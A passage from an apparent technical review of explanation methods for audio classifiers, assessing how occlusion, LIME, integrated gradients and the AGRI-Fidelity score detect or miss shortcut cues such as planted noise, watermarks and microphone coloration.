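Occlusion blanks out small patches of the spectrogram and measures how the output changes. The test does nearly the same with whole bands, and Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this favours occlusion. Occlusion's high score shows that removing small patches and removing whole bands give consistent results, but both produce unnatural audio. The other methods may be less faithful, or their results may differ from the test's partly because the model reacts to the gaps themselves.

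It is also unclear whether the researchers retrained the model after removing each band. Their outline of the method says they did, but their formula compares predictions for the original and altered spectrograms. If they retrained it, the change in predictions would show how well a new model performs without the band, not how much the original model used it. Some of the significance levels also look wrong. For SmoothGrad, the researchers list a correlation of 0.090 as highly significant and one of 0.751 as far from significant, although every machine had 200 test clips.

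### Explanations of adversarial examples

Another way to check an explanation is to cause a mistake on purpose and see whether the explanation shows the cause. Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) did this in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, using a singing detector of Schlüter and Lehner's design. They used adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to make a model give the wrong answer. They divided each excerpt into 20 blocks (five time segments by four frequency bands) and applied LIME with 8,192 masked copies per excerpt.

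Praher and colleagues began with an easy case, drawing shapes on spectrograms of instrumental music until the detector classified the music as containing singing. LIME highlighted the drawings. The researchers point out that they could have stopped there and trusted LIME.

The calculated changes were harder for LIME to find. When the researchers added to the original excerpt only the part of the change that fell in LIME's three highest-ranked blocks, the label switched in 21% to 53% of cases, depending on the direction of the switch and the type of attack. For almost any number of blocks, choosing those with the strongest changes switched more labels than choosing those LIME ranked highest.

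Three blocks may be too few when a change is spread over all 20, so the researchers also looked at excerpts where the change in one block was enough to switch the label. LIME ranked that block first in less than half of these excerpts, compared with the 5% expected from a random choice.

Praher and colleagues conclude that LIME doesn't reliably identify the most relevant parts of the input, but this experiment doesn't fully establish that. Suppose the detector reports singing when its output reaches 0.51. It gives an excerpt 0.45, of which a guitar in one block contributes 0.30. A change in another block then raises the output to 0.55. The change caused the detector to report singing, but the guitar still contributes more to the output, so LIME would be right to rank the guitar first. LIME explains the size of the output, while the experiment tests what pushed it over the threshold. Comparing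 LIME's weights before and after the change would have been a fairer test.

The result still matters for shortcuts, because a faint hum that changes many decisions may never rank at the top of an explanation. LIME's own quality score measures how well the simple model reproduces the detector's outputs. It is little help in telling whether an explanation found the right block, because its values overlapped heavily between explanations that did and those that didn't.

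### When an explanation highlights an innocent cue

The opposite mistake is a false alarm, where an explanation suggests a shortcut that the model doesn't use. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of pictures. In the first set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. The first network used the watermark as a shortcut, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

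But five explanation methods, including integrated gradients and versions of relevance propagation, highlighted the watermark for all three networks, even the one that had never seen it in training. More than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area depended on whether the test picture contained a watermark, and at most 3% on whether the watermark had been linked to the label in training. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the watermark's sharp edges. A loud click in a spectrogram might have the same effect, and the cough may have had it for the network trained on ordinary emotional speech.

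Some of this importance may be faithful. Clark and colleagues explain that a good model may need to use something unrelated to the label in order to cancel it out. As an invented audio example, suppose that one frequency band contains a crow and rain, and another contains only the same amount of rain. A classifier could then estimate

crow = first band − second band.

An explanation that highlights the second band would be correct, because the classifier does use the rain. But if rain is equally common with and without crows, it isn't a shortcut. A developer therefore has to check the dataset for a spurious correlation in addition to reading the explanation.

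### Four networks and shifted masks

Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, try to identify explanations that are faithful but highlight the wrong kind of cue. Their classifiers label recordings of chickens as healthy or unhealthy. If ventilation noise is more common in one class, a classifier may use it, and an explanation that highlights the noise will do well in a deletion test. Their method uses the fact that ventilation noise is steady while many animal sounds are brief:

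1. Train four networks of different designs on the same recordings.
2. For one clip, compute an explanation for each network with integrated gradients, and keep only the most important cells of the spectrogram. This gives four masks.
3. Count the cells that all four masks contain. (The method repeats this for lower levels of agreement.)
4. Shift each mask in time by its own random amount, with whatever runs off the end reappearing at the start, and count again. Repeat this many times and take the average.
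5. Calculate the false discovery rate (FDR), which estimates how much of the agreement would occur by chance:

FDR = (average count after shifting + 1) / (count before shifting + 1).

The reliability score is 1 − FDR, or 0 if that is negative.

If all four masks highlight a constant hum that fills one row of a hypothetical spectrogram with 1,000 columns, they agree on 1,000 cells. Shifting a full row changes nothing, so they still agree on all 1,000 afterwards. The FDR is therefore 1,001/1,001 = 1, and the reliability is 0.

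Suppose instead the masks highlight a call that fills 100 columns of one row. They agree on 100 cells. After random shifts, each mask covers a given column with probability 0.1, so all four cover it with probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. The shifted masks therefore agree on an average of 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 cells. The FDR is 1.1/101, or about 0.01, and the reliability is 0.99.

If one clip contains both sounds, in different rows, the masks agree on 1,100 cells before shifting and 1,000.1 after. The FDR is then 1,001.1/1,101, or about 0.91, so the reliability is about 0.09. The formula pools all cells with the same level of agreement, so the hum also lowers the call's score. A low score is a warning about the whole explanation and doesn't identify the part that caused it.

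### Results with planted noise

To test the method, Madabushi and colleagues added high-frequency noise to every unhealthy recording. The FDR stayed near 1 at all levels of agreement for 81 of the 121 unhealthy clips and 19 of the 139 healthy ones. If we count every unhealthy clip as a case to detect, the method found 67% of them, and 81% of its warnings were correct.

That assumes the networks used the noise in every unhealthy clip, which the researchers didn't test directly. The 40 missed clips may include some that the networks recognised in another way. The evidence is better for the 81 flagged clips, where masking the cells that the networks agreed on lowered the four networks' confidence by an average of 0.45 to 0.85, compared with 0.18 to 0.52 for the other unhealthy clips. Those cells probably mattered, but a steady band of noise may also cover more of the spectrogram, and masking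 more sound should lower confidence more.

The reliability score was misleading for CoughLIME, a version of LIME designed for coughs. CoughLIME had the highest average reliability of four explanation methods (0.67) but by far the lowest fidelity (0.15), which is the drop in confidence when the highlighted parts are removed. According to Madabushi and colleagues, it often highlighted brief sounds in the unhealthy clips instead of the noise that ran through them. Its explanations scored as reliable because they overlooked this noise, which was the planted cue. Many of these explanations would fail the researchers' requirement of both high fidelity and a low FDR, but the reliability score alone would not rule them out.

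The method discounts steady cues, even when they are real symptoms. If a sick bird wheezed throughout a clip, the method would treat the wheeze as it treats a fan. But a brief sound that all four networks use as a shortcut, like the coughs that Bolaños and colleagues planted in happy speech, would get the same 0.99 as the call in the example. Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge this for sensor clicks and microphone disturbances. Using four networks doesn't prevent this, because networks trained on the same recordings can all learn the same shortcut.

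The researchers also interpret low reliability on raw barn recordings as a sign of shortcut learning. The low reliability does suggest that the explanations highlight steady sounds. But to show that the networks use barn noise as a shortcut, the researchers would need to swap the noise between healthy and unhealthy recordings and check whether the networks' predictions change.

### Cues that an explanation has no way to show

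The parts into which an explanation divides the audio also limit what it can show, as with the electrical hum that runs through every time segment. A microphone causes a similar problem, because microphones pick up some frequencies better than others. If *X*(*t*, *f*) is the strength of the sound at time *t* and frequency *f*, and *H*(*f*) is the microphone's response, the logarithmic spectrogram contains

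log *X*(*t*, *f*) + log *H*(*f*).

The microphone's effect is the same at every moment of the clip. Masking one stretch leaves that effect in all the others, so a curve of importance over time has no point that corresponds to it.

Such a curve could even suggest a plausible but wrong medical explanation. Suppose a clinic recorded its patients with a microphone that weakens everything above 4,000 Hz, and a classifier recognises patients by this reduction. The curve would probably peak at "s" sounds, which have a lot of energy in that range. A clinician might conclude that the patients pronounce "s" differently, because the curve would correctly show when the evidence occurs but not what it is.

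An explanation divided by frequency would do better, because it could highlight the range above 4,000 Hz. Buck and colleagues suggest that removing bands can reveal reliance on frequencies that vary between recording devices. The bands have to be narrow enough to separate different sounds. In their test, a 50 Hz electrical hum and the rumble of a motor would both fall in the lowest band, which ends at 1,600 Hz. Shapley values for named measurements could also help if one of the measurements compared high- and low-frequency energy. A concept vector learned from the same recordings with and without the microphone's effect could help too, if somebody already suspected the microphone.

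None of these would show whether the cue comes from the microphone or the illness, since real difficulty with "s" would affect the same frequencies. To find out, a researcher could filter the healthy speakers' test recordings to imitate the patients' microphone. The microphone would be the likely cause if the classifier then labelled more of these speakers as patients, but a filter that altered the sound just as much in some other way had little effect.

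The closest test of this problem used images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Importance maps could find the tag and the stripes but did poorly with the blur. TCAV also struggled with the blur, even when the researchers tested for it specifically. Blur is a reasonable, if loose, analogy for a microphone's effect, since both alter what is already there instead of adding a separate object. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to other types of data.

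They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on a spurious cue. People who didn't know about the possible cues gave these classifiers a median rating of 4 when they saw only the predictions and 3 when they also saw explanations. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifiers. Among people who did know, only those who saw TCAV results rejected them, with a median of 2. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations.

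An explanation that highlights nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the model uses no shortcut. Checking more examples can reveal a cue that appears in only some of them, such as the source tag on the horse pictures. It would not reveal the effect of the clinic's microphone, because an explanation drawn as a curve over time would leave out that effect in every clip.
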